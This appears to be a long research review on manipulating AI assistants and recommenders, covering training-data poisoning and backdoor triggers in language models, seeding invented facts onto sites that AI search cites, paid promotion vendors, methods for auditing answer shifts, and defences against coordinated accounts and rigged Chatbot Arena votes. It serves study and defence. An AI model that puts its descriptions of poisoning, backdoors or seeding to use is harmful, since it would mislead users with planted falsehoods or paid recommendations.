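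A later paper, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026), examined groups of equal size. Groups that attach the same label to the same mark act like one large group. Groups with unrelated marks can rely only on their own numbers, so splitting a movement into four unrelated campaigns leaves each with a quarter of the strength. Groups that attach different labels to the same mark lose their guarantees altogether.

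The team also tested its new bound on trained classifiers, using synthetic records and US census data. The bound held in all 60 tests of one type of classifier and failed in two of 60 tests of a simpler type. But in 17 of the 60 set-ups, it was too weak to guarantee anything.

Companies that pay for recommendations usually work against each other. Two bicycle brands that both want to be the answer to "which road bike is best?" are trying to teach the model different answers to the same question. This fits the prisoner's dilemma that Nestaas and colleagues found among sellers competing for an assistant's recommendation.

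### Fans who move one song

People can act collectively without fake accounts or false claims. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who each add the same song by a little-known artist to one of their own playlists. They took a recommendation model that the streaming service Deezer had used, trained it on about a million real Spotify playlists, and counted how often it recommended the song to other people.

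The song's placement mattered more than the number of fans. When fans inserted the song at random in about 200 playlists, or 0.02% of the total, it had no effect. When they put it straight after a song that few other playlists contained, the model recommended it for roughly 0.5% of other playlists, about 23 times its share of the training data. Because so few playlists show what should follow an obscure song, one more can outweigh the rest. The rare mark works the same way in a system that assigns labels instead of ranking songs.

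With about 2,000 playlists, the same method got the song recommended for about 2% of other playlists. Ten times as many fans produced fewer than five times as many recommendations. The lost recommendations were spread across many other artists, with no sign that any one of them lost a disproportionate share. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that one person with many playlists, or an already famous artist, could use the same technique.

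Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what others saw. The researchers also trained a small language model to recommend books from readers' histories. When simulated mainstream readers added neglected books to their shelves, the model served readers with niche tastes better and lost little accuracy overall. But 80% of the simulated mainstream readers took part, so the test does not show what a small group could do.

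### How much carries over to language models

The theorem gives no figure for ChatGPT. It covers classifiers, which pick from a fixed list of labels, whereas an assistant can write anything and can draw on text that never mentions the question it is answering. A model learns that Paris is the capital of France from travel guides, football reports and novels as well as from sentences that say so. The documents that compete with a false claim about France's capital are therefore hard to count, which makes ξ and Δ hard to estimate. The theorem also assumes that the firm trains on everything the group submits, but developers filter their data and train the model further afterwards.

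The theorem's definition of success is also narrower than a propagandist's. The classifier only has to respond to records that contain the mark, and it can label résumés without the mark as before. A company that wants a model to mention its name to strangers needs an effect that works without the mark, because it can't expect them to type a special character.

Competing material does seem to matter here too. Honest requests weakened the attack on a shared memory only when they were about the same subject, and 100 malicious ratings still worked among 10,000 others unrelated to the planted claim. The best-known experiment on language-model training fits the same pattern.

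### What 250 documents did

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained an ordinary passage followed by a trigger string and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger but write normally otherwise.

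The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250 it worked on models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers counted the attack as a clear success if the text's perplexity, or unpredictability, rose by 50 after the trigger, and it rose by more than 200.

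The team found the same dependence on numbers with two other behaviours: switching from English to German after a trigger, and complying with harmful requests. The researchers taught the second behaviour to a finished model in a further round of training called fine-tuning. Increasing the number of clean fine-tuning examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

The Digital Forensic Research Lab cited this experiment in its warning about Pravda pages in training data, but it does not show that 250 pages can change a model's answers about Ukraine, or about anything else that people ask in plain words. A trigger string can be almost absent from the rest of the web, so the 250 documents were virtually the only examples of what should follow it. A false claim about a war has to compete with everything else in the training data on that subject. The attack was also designed to leave ordinary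 answers unchanged, and the models still wrote normally without the trigger.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) gives further evidence that such triggers rarely affect ordinary use. After the full course of training, the poisoned models never produced the planted behaviour in the main test of requests without the trigger, and produced it at most 0.06% of the time in two other tests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though continued training on clean text gradually weakened the German one.

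The failure with 100 documents also shows a limit of the theorem. The theorem assumes a classifier that has learned its data almost perfectly, so if hardly anything competes with a mark, the guarantee is close to 100% for a group of any size. Real models, however, need a certain number of examples before they pick up a pattern. For a trigger, then, the absolute number of documents matters up to a point, while their share of the training data hardly matters.

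Even that has exceptions. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used fine-tuning to try to make models answer "Michael" in German. On Qwen3-8B, 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones worked, and 400 did not. Models process training data in batches, and the effect faded at about the point where a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average, so the share of poisoned data did matter in this case. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples with no clean data also hardly worked, producing German answers at most 4% of the time. Presumably the model needs ordinary examples to learn that Michael is a special case.

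### Changing an ordinary answer

False documents can also change ordinary answers, but in the experiments that show this, they made up a much larger share of the training data. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained models on data that included false Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires.

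After training on 100 such passages, the models produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts. Most of the prompts were ordinary requests, such as for a summary or a public briefing, that didn't mention arson, so the effect needed no trigger. The effect is real, but its exact rate is uncertain because the number of affected answers varied from 2 to 8 out of 12 between training runs.

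Those 100 passages made up 1.76% of the training text in that round, about 11,000 times the share that 250 documents had in the largest model trained by Souly and colleagues. If the effect depends on the share, matching it in that model's training would take about 2.7 million documents of the length they used, but if it depends on the number, 100 passages would be enough. These experiments don't establish which is true, and this is probably the most important gap in the evidence for anyone worried about propaganda in training data.

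Other results suggest that the amount of competing true material also matters. In *Layer of Truth* (2025), models given further training shifted towards false answers to simple factual questions, such as what ice hockey players hit, as the poisoned share of the training data rose. Even at a share of 90% or 100%, the models gave the false answer only 55% to 64% of the time. The shifts tended to come suddenly after long periods of stability, so a campaign could show no effect for a while and then a large one.

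Adding documents increases the effect, but not indefinitely. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a "belief rate" for false facts in Qwen3-8B that rose from 8% with one document per fact to 28% with 100. Another 400 documents per fact added only four percentage points. Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on false capitals, such as Berlin for France. Two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases after training on 500 statements per country, but in none after training on 1,000.

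Yet the false capitals had a limited effect when the models were given another task. Tian and Rizoiu used the models' yes-or-no answers in a game to pick a country's capital from eight cities. Across eight models, the false capital beat the true one in at least 95.8% of direct comparisons, but training on the false capital raised its selection rate in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. A model can repeat a planted sentence without using it consistently, as also happened with the malicious ratings.

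The poisoned share of the training data does matter when the goal is to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that a model's general ability to predict clean text declined as a power of that share. The members of r/poisonai, whose posts are a minute fraction of the web, therefore have little chance of damaging a large model in general, though they had much more success with one question that hardly any other page answered.

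### The scale of each route

The table lists the smallest or most typical successful effort in each experiment or campaign. The effects differ too much for the numbers to form a ranking.

| Route | Number of items | Share of the data | Effect | Did more volume help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked résumés (Hardt and colleagues) | Fewer than 125 | Under 0.5% | The classifier gives marked résumés a chosen skill | Yes, up to a threshold |
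| Playlists (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner) | About 200 | 0.02% | The song is recommended for about 0.5% of other playlists | Yes, with less gain from each extra playlist |
| Trigger in a model's first training (Souly and colleagues) | 250 documents | 0.00016% for the largest model | Gibberish after the trigger, normal answers otherwise | 100 failed; 250 and 500 both worked |
| False posts in further training (Tian and Rizoiu) | 100 passages | 1.76% | A false claim in 15 of 36 ordinary answers | Unclear for the posts; yes for false capitals |
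| Ratings (Hillel and colleagues) | 100 | About 1% | A false headline in 73% of choices between two | Yes; the number mattered more than the share |
| Search suggestions (Wang, Mi and colleagues) | About 160 recorded visits in a month | Unknown | A phrase first in the list | Probably, but the team ran only one campaign |
| Semantic cache (*Similarity Is Not Validity*) | One query | Does not apply | A wrong answer to similar questions | Only for getting in first when an entry expires |
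| Shared memory (Dong and colleagues) | 10 to 15 requests, each in several versions | Most of the examples the agent consults | The wrong item in 76.8% of later requests | Yes, where honest requests competed |
| Comment on a page that already ranks (Zhang and colleagues) | One page | One of the few pages retrieved | An invented name in 22% to 37% of reports | Three pages did better than one; a whole forum added little or nothing |
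| Paid articles (Tang and colleagues) | Up to hundreds or thousands per client | 4.5% to 20% of cited pages | Clients named in 52% of answers, with no baseline | No link between volume and naming |

The smallest efforts worked against systems that draw on very few items when they answer. A cache returns one stored answer, and a research agent may read a dozen pages, so a planted item competes with only those few. An item planted in training data competes with everything else in that data on the same subject.

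Few of these efforts need many people. One person could write 250 documents, poison a cache or submit 100 ratings. The number of people matters mainly when a system limits what each account can contribute or checks for repeated behavior by the same account.

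## Measuring whether answers have been moved

Assistants named the Chinese publishing network's clients in 52% of the answers that Tang and colleagues collected, but nobody knows how often they would have named them without the paid articles. To measure a campaign's effect, a researcher needs both figures. For a question q, let p₁(q) be the naming rate with the campaign running and p₀(q) the rate at the same moment without it. If w(q) is the share of people's questions that take this form, the effect is

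effect = sum over all q of w(q) · [p₁(q) − p₀(q)].

If assistants name a brand in 50% of answers to each question, and would have named it in 40% without the manipulation, the effect is 10 percentage points.

Outsiders can estimate p₁ by asking the model the question many times. They cannot observe p₀ once the campaign has started, and they don't know w because developers keep their logs private. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) points out that Google tells site owners which searches lead people to their pages, but AI companies offer nothing equivalent.

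### How much answers vary without a campaign

Even p₁ takes some work to estimate. Search Engine Land's *What repeated ChatGPT runs reveal about brand visibility* describes a test by Mike Sonders, who sells software for tracking brands in AI answers. He asked the free version of ChatGPT 12 questions about business software, 100 times each, without logging in and from a different IP address each time. A typical answer named about 10 brands, but the 100 answers to each question named an average of 44 different brands in total. Only about five brands per question appeared in at least 80% of the answers. For accounting software, these were well-known brands such as QuickBooks and Xero.

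Other brands appear in some answers and not in others. If ChatGPT consistently names a brand in 40% of answers, someone who asks once before a campaign and once afterwards has a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) of seeing the brand only in the second answer, and the same chance of seeing it only in the first. A vendor who can ask five times afterwards has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer that names the brand to show the client. According to Sonders, most tracking tools check each question only once per period.

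In a separate study, 600 volunteers put 12 prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI nearly 3,000 times. Two answers to the same prompt gave the same list of brands less than one time in 100, Search Engine Land reported. This figure overstates how much the answers vary, because two lists of ten brands count as different if a single brand changes.

In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) measured how much the lists differ. In July 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 200 questions, repeating each question 50 times per assistant from Germany and 50 times from the United States, and collected 60,000 responses. Two answers to the same question from the same assistant and country had on average 60% of their combined items in common, and the first item differed 32% of the time. ChatGPT's lists still varied somewhat when it had used the same search query and cited the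 same sites.

Some questions got much steadier answers than others. Differences between individual questions accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, assistant and country together accounted for less than 5%. The researchers' own questions got steadier answers than those from existing collections, so an audit that uses only questions written by its own team may underestimate the noise.

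Most of the day-to-day change also seems to be due to chance. Over about 45 days, Schulte and colleagues found that the sources an assistant cited on consecutive days overlapped by 34% to 42% on average, depending on the subject. When they repeated questions within 24 hours, the overlap was almost the same, at 32% to 43%.

Assistants can give very different answers to the same question. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, but Perplexity never listed it. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, 2026) compared Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini on 11,500 queries and found that their sources overlapped by less than 20% on average.

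Even one company's website and developer service can give different results. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 shopping questions to both versions of ChatGPT a fraction of a second apart. The cited sites overlapped by only 12% on average. The two versions may have been running different models, but the researchers couldn't check, because the website does not show logged-out visitors which model it uses. The ChatGPT results in the study of the Chinese network came from a developer service, which is a further reason to treat them with caution.

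Answers can also vary by account. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), real users pasted 13 set questions into their own chatbots. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports that the same prompt can get different answers in a real user's session and from a model with no stored information about the user. An audit with fresh accounts therefore measures what a new visitor would see.

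### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to tell a naming rate of 40% from one of 50%. By the usual standards, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should detect a real change of this size 80% of the time. The number of independent answers needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to those two standards. With p₀ = 0.4 and p₁ = 0.5, each group needs about 385 answers. To detect a rise from 40% to 45%, each would need about 1,530.

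Repeated answers to one question are not independent, because some questions favour a brand and others do not. If the auditor asks each question m times, and answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ, the requirement grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With three runs per question and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2. Each group then needs about 770 answers, or 257 questions each asked three times.

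This assumes that the two groups use different questions. Asking the same questions before and after a campaign requires fewer questions, because any question that always favours the brand does so in both rounds and cancels out. If only the campaign changed the naming rates, and it raised them all equally, 65 questions asked three times in each round would be enough. Real campaigns probably affect only some questions, which would increase the number needed.

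Schulte and colleagues recommend running each question at least seven times a day to track a brand, because the standard error of the share of answers that name the brand then falls below 10 percentage points on average. That average probably includes many brands that assistants name almost always or almost never, which are easy to measure. For a brand named in 40% of answers, the standard error after seven runs is about 19 points. The researchers also recommend combining two to four weeks of results, which reduces the error much more.

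Comparisons between websites have the same problem. In a sample of 200 questions about running gear, *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) found that Tom's Guide received about 9.5% of the citations and Runner's World about 6%. The 95% confidence intervals overlapped, at 5.5% to 12.5% for Tom's Guide and 4% to 8% for Runner's World, so a marketer could easily mistake a chance difference for a real lead.

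### What each kind of test can prove

Collecting more answers reduces the effect of chance but doesn't supply the missing p₀. A one-off audit, however large, shows only how assistants answered while the campaign was running. Most of the evidence about the Pravda network and the Chinese accounts comes from such audits.

A before-and-after test uses the earlier answers as a stand-in for p₀, so it counts everything else that changed in the meantime as an effect of the campaign. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a website that altered some of its pages to attract AI assistants. Its visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold, but visits to the pages it had left alone also rose 3.5-fold, because ChatGPT itself was growing. After allowing for this growth, the analysts estimated that the alterations had multiplied visits by 1.82, with a 95% interval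 of 1.31 to 2.54. Even that estimate is weakly supported, because a placebo test, which checks whether a similar effect appears at times when nothing was altered, gave a p-value of 0.16.

Control questions can do for answers what the unaltered pages did for visits. The auditor asks about the campaign's subject and about a similar subject that the campaign ignored, then compares the changes:

effect ≈ (after − before) for the targeted questions − (after − before) for the controls.

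If the client's naming rate rises from 40% to 52% while a similar brand's rises from 41% to 46%, the estimated effect is 12 − 5 = 7 points. This estimate is valid only if the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount. A direct rival is a poor control because it may lose mentions when the client gains them, which would inflate the estimate. A brand from another product category avoids that problem but may be less comparable.

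Researchers can make a controlled comparison by emulating retrieval. In the procedure set out in *From Experience to Skill* (2026), they save the list of pages a search returned, have a model answer from it, replace one page with an altered version, and have the model answer again. Only the altered page and the model's randomness differ between the two runs. This method does not show whether a live engine would find the page, a limitation that *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) notes in one such test.

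Testing with a saved list of pages omits the search stage, which can reverse a result. Martinez describes a simulation that included this stage. Optimising the main text of pages made them about 9% less likely to appear among the top 20 results and reduced their final citations by 6%, a loss that a test with a saved list would have missed.

| Design | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
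| One-off audit | An assistant gave a certain answer or cited a certain page | What it would have answered without the campaign |
| Before-and-after test | The answers changed | Whether the campaign, chance or something else changed them |
| Before-and-after test with control questions | The targeted answers changed more than similar ones | Whether both sets would otherwise have changed equally |
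| Emulated retrieval | An altered page changes the answer once the model has it | Whether a live search would return the page |
| Live seeding of invented facts | Published text reached a public assistant's answers | Whether the same effort would work on a subject with real competition |

### Planting invented facts on the live web

Live seeding avoids the missing baseline problem. If a researcher invents a fact and confirms that no assistant mentions it before planting it, p₀ is practically zero, and any later appearance must come from the planted text.

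In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked ten assistants 120 questions each to see which sites they cited. The assistants were ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese ones: DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao. The researchers then tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms connected with those sites. On 15 of the platforms, neither step was very difficult.

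For their broadest test, they invented ten subjects and published one post about each on Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers. The posts contained made-up names and figures, called markers, that the researchers could recognise in an answer. They then put three questions about each subject to all ten assistants every day for a week, which produced 210 answers per subject and 2,100 in total.

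| Invented subject | Answers citing a post | Answers repeating a marker | Assistants that cited a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photography project | 58.1% | 56.2% | 8 |
| Snack shop | 51.0% | 47.6% | 7 |
| Abstract concept | 36.2% | 34.8% | 6 |
| Bookstore | 36.2% | 31.9% | 5 |
| Soymilk shop | 35.2% | 30.5% | 5 |
| Theme park | 32.4% | 28.1% | 5 |
| Television show | 29.5% | 24.3% | 6 |
| Toy | 22.9% | 17.6% | 4 |
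| Smart-home device | 22.4% | 16.7% | 3 |
| Scented storage box | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| All | 32.4% | 28.8% | – |

Three ordinary posts were enough to get invented details into more than a quarter of the answers. This is much stronger evidence than a single hoax like Thomas Germain's, and it comes from public products rather than a laboratory copy. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited posts on the most subjects, while DeepSeek cited none. The storage box seems to have failed because the assistants misread its name.

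That explanation implies that the questions named the invented subjects. The 28.8% therefore applies when people ask about a name they already know and nobody else has written on the subject. It does not show how often an assistant would mention the soymilk shop when someone asks where to get breakfast.

The overall rates are also less precise than they look. Liu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 30.4% to 34.4% for citations, calculated as if all 2,100 answers were independent. If the ten subjects are the independent units instead, the interval is about 21% to 44%.

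In an earlier run, in April 2026, the team published 27 articles across nine platforms on an invented engineering method, an invented keyboard, and a question people were already writing about, whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years. Of 1,004 answers in the first week, 17.5% cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated a marker.

From each assistant's first citation onwards, markers appeared in 32.2% of answers about the engineering method, but in only 3 of 85 about programmers' jobs and 4 of 85 about the keyboard. The difference between the engineering method and programmers' jobs fits the idea that existing coverage protects a subject. However, the keyboard was just as new as the engineering method, so novelty alone doesn't guarantee success. The keyboard questions were about what to buy, and established keyboards may have crowded out the invented one.

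Choosing the right site mattered more than publishing a lot. The team wrote pairs of matching articles about five little-known travel destinations and put one of each pair on a site that assistants often cited and the other on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site always showed up first. The most successful of the other sites needed 20 articles before any assistant cited one, and 40 articles on a self-hosted WordPress blog got no citations within a week.

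In a separate test on Sohu, citations rose from 24 with one article to 128 with 20 articles. This is weak evidence that publishing more articles helps, because the team used a different invented subject for each number of articles. There also appear to have been only 50 answers for each subject, and one answer can cite several articles, so a fivefold rise in citations need not mean that five times as many answers changed.

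The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented imaging technique. Within 28 minutes the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites, and within another hour Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. This connects a payment to a changed answer, which the study of the Chinese publishing network could not do, but a single purchase can't show how often such services work.

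### The ethics of seeding

Zhang and colleagues avoided seeding because it puts false statements where strangers can find them. Liu and colleagues tried to limit the harm by excluding the topics of health, finance, politics and public safety. They deleted their posts within four weeks of the end of each experiment and reported their findings to all ten companies, six of which acknowledged the report.

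In one experiment, the team removed all its articles after the eleventh day, but Doubao was still citing the invented engineering method on the fifteenth. The team could not delete the vendor's posts because it did not control the accounts, so it could only ask for their removal.

The researchers also did not always follow their own rules. They say their travel articles, which were about real places, avoided safety claims, but some warned of toxic gas or polluted water. They used these details as markers without checking that they were true. Their articles about programmers' jobs attributed an invented statistic to an invented research firm, which could have misled someone following a real debate.

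Researchers can study some questions without planting falsehoods. The secret codes they used to detect shared copies of web pages could hardly mislead anyone. A code can show that a page reached an answer, but not that an assistant would recommend a product because of it. An invented product that nobody can buy comes closer to testing that, but it causes some confusion. Live seeding is hardest to justify for elections and medicine, where the answer matters most, so the evidence on those topics will probably have to come from emulated tests and from developers.

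### Cited, mentioned, endorsed or believed

A campaign can get its pages cited but have little influence on the answers. After Perplexity first cited the articles on the invented engineering method, it cited them in 37.1% of its answers but never repeated a marker from them. Counting citations also misses most of the pages a model may have read. In tests by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT's developer service retrieved about 37 web pages per answer but cited only about three. Results also depend on which pages are counted, and the figure for the Chinese network ranged from 4.5% to 20% for this reason.

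An assistant may repeat a claim in order to reject it, as most of the answers that linked to the Pravda network did, so a mention is not necessarily an endorsement. Assistants also differ in how strongly they recommend things. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the answers in which it recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. Being named by ChatGPT may therefore be worth more to a seller, although the researchers did not test how shoppers responded.

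Liu and colleagues did not try to measure whether people believe the answer. To measure this, an experimenter would have to show people different versions of an answer and compare their opinions or purchases afterwards.

The wording of a question can determine the result even without a campaign. Martinez cites a study of 112 start-ups in which ChatGPT recognised 99.4% of the products when the question named them, but mentioned them in only 3.32% of answers to open questions about what to use. A vendor who asks "what do you know about this brand?" will therefore nearly always be able to report that the model recognises it. Leading prompts probably also explain much of the gap between NewsGuard's results and those of Alyukov and colleagues. Similarly, malicious ratings changed choices between two statements far more than they changed open answers. An auditor should therefore report results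 for open, neutral and leading questions separately.

### Mistakes in the scoring

People or software also have to classify thousands of answers. Searching for a brand's name is easy, but Schulte and colleagues warn that it misses abbreviations and can match parts of other words. Their list of sports brands included On, a shoe company whose name appears inside many ordinary words.

Many researchers use a language model as the judge instead. If the judge correctly recognises a share s of the answers that endorse a claim, and correctly clears a share c of those that don't, then a true rate of p produces a measured rate of

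p · s + (1 − p) · (1 − c).

Suppose s is 90% and c is 95%. If only 2% of answers really endorse the claim, the judge will flag 6.7%, and most of those will be false alarms. If its error rates are the same before and after a campaign, a real rise of 10 points will appear as 8.5 points. But if the judge makes more mistakes on the campaign's style of writing, it could report a change where there was none.

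Martinez recommends using a judge from a different model family than the one that wrote the answers, not telling the judge which condition each answer came from, and checking a sample by hand. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues did a hand check, in which two people reviewed the lists that a model had extracted from 180 responses. They found no mistakes in the first items and mistakes in 1.1% of the full lists. Extracting a list is much easier than judging whether a paragraph endorses a rumour, so a low error rate in extraction does not guarantee a low one in judging.

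### What a developer could publish

A developer can produce the comparison that outsiders lack. It could take a random sample of real questions, so that each kind counts in proportion to how often people ask it. The model would answer each question several times with the suspected pages available to the search tool and several times with them blocked, with everything else, including the model version and the date, kept the same. The difference between the two sets of answers would estimate the campaign's effect through search. The estimate would be too low if the claim had already spread to unblocked pages, as the "one king and four queens" slogan may have done.

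The company could publish totals for each country and model version without releasing anyone's conversations: how many questions it sampled, how often the assistant searched the web, how often the search returned the suspected pages, and how often the answer cited them or endorsed the claim in each condition. The totals should include answers without a search. In the tests by Schulte and colleagues, 57.8% of ChatGPT's answers had no citations, so a page that appeared in 20% of the answers with citations would appear in only about 8% of all answers. A dated list of changes to the model and the search tool would also help outsiders interpret their own before-and-after tests.

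European law may force OpenAI to disclose some of this. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search had about 159 million, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI has four months from notification to comply with the extra obligations, which include a yearly independent audit and access to data for vetted researchers.

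Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the EU's designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the part that converses. Researchers may therefore find it easier to get data about planted web pages than about ratings or memory. Existing logs would show which pages reached which answers, but only OpenAI could rerun the questions with those pages blocked.

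## Defences against coordinated accounts

A company that finds its assistant's answers have shifted still has to decide which ratings, posts or pages to discount. Separate caches and memories limit the spread of some attacks, and filters catch some planted pages. But most filters judge one item at a time, so a group can get past them by sending a thousand items that each look ordinary. To stop such a group, the company has to work out how many people control the accounts behind the items and whether those people are acting together.

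Suppose 200 honest people rate an answer once each, and 90% favour the correct version. Then 50 hostile accounts rate against it 20 times each. The correct version now has 180 favourable ratings out of 1,200, or 15%. If the company counts only one rating per account, hostile ratings fall from 1,000 to 50, and the correct version's share rises to 180 out of 250, or 72%. But if the attackers open 1,000 accounts and rate once from each, the share drops back to 15%.

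This is the Sybil problem that Douceur described in 2002. A limit per account is effective only to the extent that accounts are expensive to open. In the example, 161 hostile accounts are enough to give the wrong version a majority. If each account requires a phone number that costs $2, the group needs about $320. If an identity check raises the price to $50 per account, the group needs about $8,000, which would deter a prankster but probably not a government.

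Stricter checks also drive away honest people. If half of the 200 honest raters refuse to show identification, a majority takes only 81 hostile accounts instead of 161. The check still helps if it raises the cost of an account by a larger factor than it reduces the number of honest raters.

### Giving suspicious ratings less weight

Companies can also combine ratings by taking the median, the middle score when all the scores are in order, instead of the average. If nine honest accounts give a reply 8 out of 10 and one hostile account gives it 0, the average falls to 7.2 but the median stays at 8. The median stays there until hostile accounts make up half of the total. With ten hostile accounts against nine honest ones, it drops to 0. A median therefore protects well against a few extreme ratings but badly against a group that can easily create accounts. For thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings,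 taking the median is the same as taking a majority vote.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the idea to training. The method estimates each rater's preferences separately, then looks for the model behaviour with the best median score across raters, leaning towards low estimates where data is scarce. With d features describing each reply and n units of preference data, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). The price is a worse result than the best possible behaviour, by up to about

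√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where k is the number of raters. More raters shrink the first term but enlarge the second, unless the amount of data grows faster than the square of k. The researchers describe this as an inherent trade-off between discouraging lies and serving the raters well. Their proof also assumes a simple linear link between a reply's features and its score, which the reward models behind large assistants don't have. And it concerns a rater who lies alone. Someone who controls 80 of 150 raters controls the median.

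Weighting by an account's record means the owner has to behave well for a while before the account is useful. In Meta's experiment with "helpers" and "trolls", this worked even when half the users were trolls. Tang and colleagues found that none of the Chinese publishing network's main Bilibili accounts had posted ordinary content for a year before turning to paid articles, so a rule requiring a year of normal activity would have hurt the network badly. But 250 accounts had old registrations and first posted only in 2024 or later, and another 69 had resumed posting after at least a year of silence, so registration dates alone are a poor test. A company would need to look at what an account did in the meantime, and operators who knew this could have software write a year of harmless posts.

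Sampling ratings at random has a more limited use. A random tenth of the 1,200 ratings in the first example would still favour the correct version only about 15% of the time. Sampling helps when the number of hostile items matters more than their share, as it did when Hillel and colleagues planted a false headline with 100 ratings. If a developer trained on one rating in ten, only about ten of those 100 would be used, and the group would have to send ten times as many to have 100 used.

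A delay before training gives a company time to notice that many accounts have suddenly started rewarding the same claim. It also leaves the group behind them unsure which of its ratings worked. Cursor, which turns reactions into a new model in about five hours, has little time for such checks. The feedback-poisoning experiments included neither sampling nor delay, so the case for both relies on arithmetic and common sense.

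### Signs that accounts work together

Accounts under common control tend to share targets, wording and timing. Tang and colleagues used all three to find the Chinese network. When one Bilibili account posted about a client, another typically did so within 24 hours. Random timing would have made the gap about 90 hours. One title pattern, for a top-ten list of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. About 14% of the promotional titles the researchers compared were nearly identical to a title on another account. Among random pairs of titles on the same topic, 0.09% were that similar.

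These patterns were also harder to change than the articles. As the network moved away from rankings in 2026, a filter trained on rankings would have missed more and more of its articles. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend that platforms screen accounts instead of articles. Catching even some of the accounts would have an effect, since 116 high-volume accounts, under 6% of those analysed, carried more than a quarter of the paid articles.

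Because honest accounts vastly outnumber hostile ones, even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than hostile ones. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, 1,000 of them hostile, and its detector catches 90% of the hostile accounts while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 900 hostile accounts and 9,990 honest ones. Banning them all would be indefensible, although asking them for further proof might be acceptable. Real detectors could easily do worse. The rule Tang and colleagues used accepted only five of the seven ordinary accounts in its test sample.

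A gentler defence is for the assistant to count near-copies as one source. Suppose it retrieves eight pages about road bikes, of which five recommend brand A and three recommend brand B, but four of the five pages for brand A share the same long passage. Brand A leads five to three by number of pages, but brand B leads three to two if the four copies count as one source. The extra copies add no evidence because they all rest on the same writer's knowledge. The same is true when fifty newspapers reprint an honest news agency report, so merging copies doesn't imply that anyone did something wrong.

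Tang and colleagues recommend this to assistant providers but did not test it. The 1,185 articles in their bicycle campaign had 716 different titles, so the simplest version, merging articles with identical titles, would have removed about 40% of them. Comparing whole passages would presumably catch more, but a language model can reword an article for almost nothing. An assistant would then have to treat articles as one source based on which accounts published them. It often cannot see those accounts, since most of the assistants reached the network through copies on other sites.

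### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

The best tests of defences against coordinated raters come from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena. Visitors type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes rank models and don't directly change any answers, but the site, like an assistant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, is vulnerable because it accepts opinions from strangers. A high rank is valuable publicity, so companies have a reason to cheat.

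The site gives each model a score that best explains all the votes together. If two models have scores a and b, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A model that leads another by 100 points wins 64% of the time. Because the site fits all the scores together, a vote can help a model that wasn't in the contest. For example, if a company's model ranks just below model B, a vote for model C over B lowers B's score, and the company's model may then pass B.

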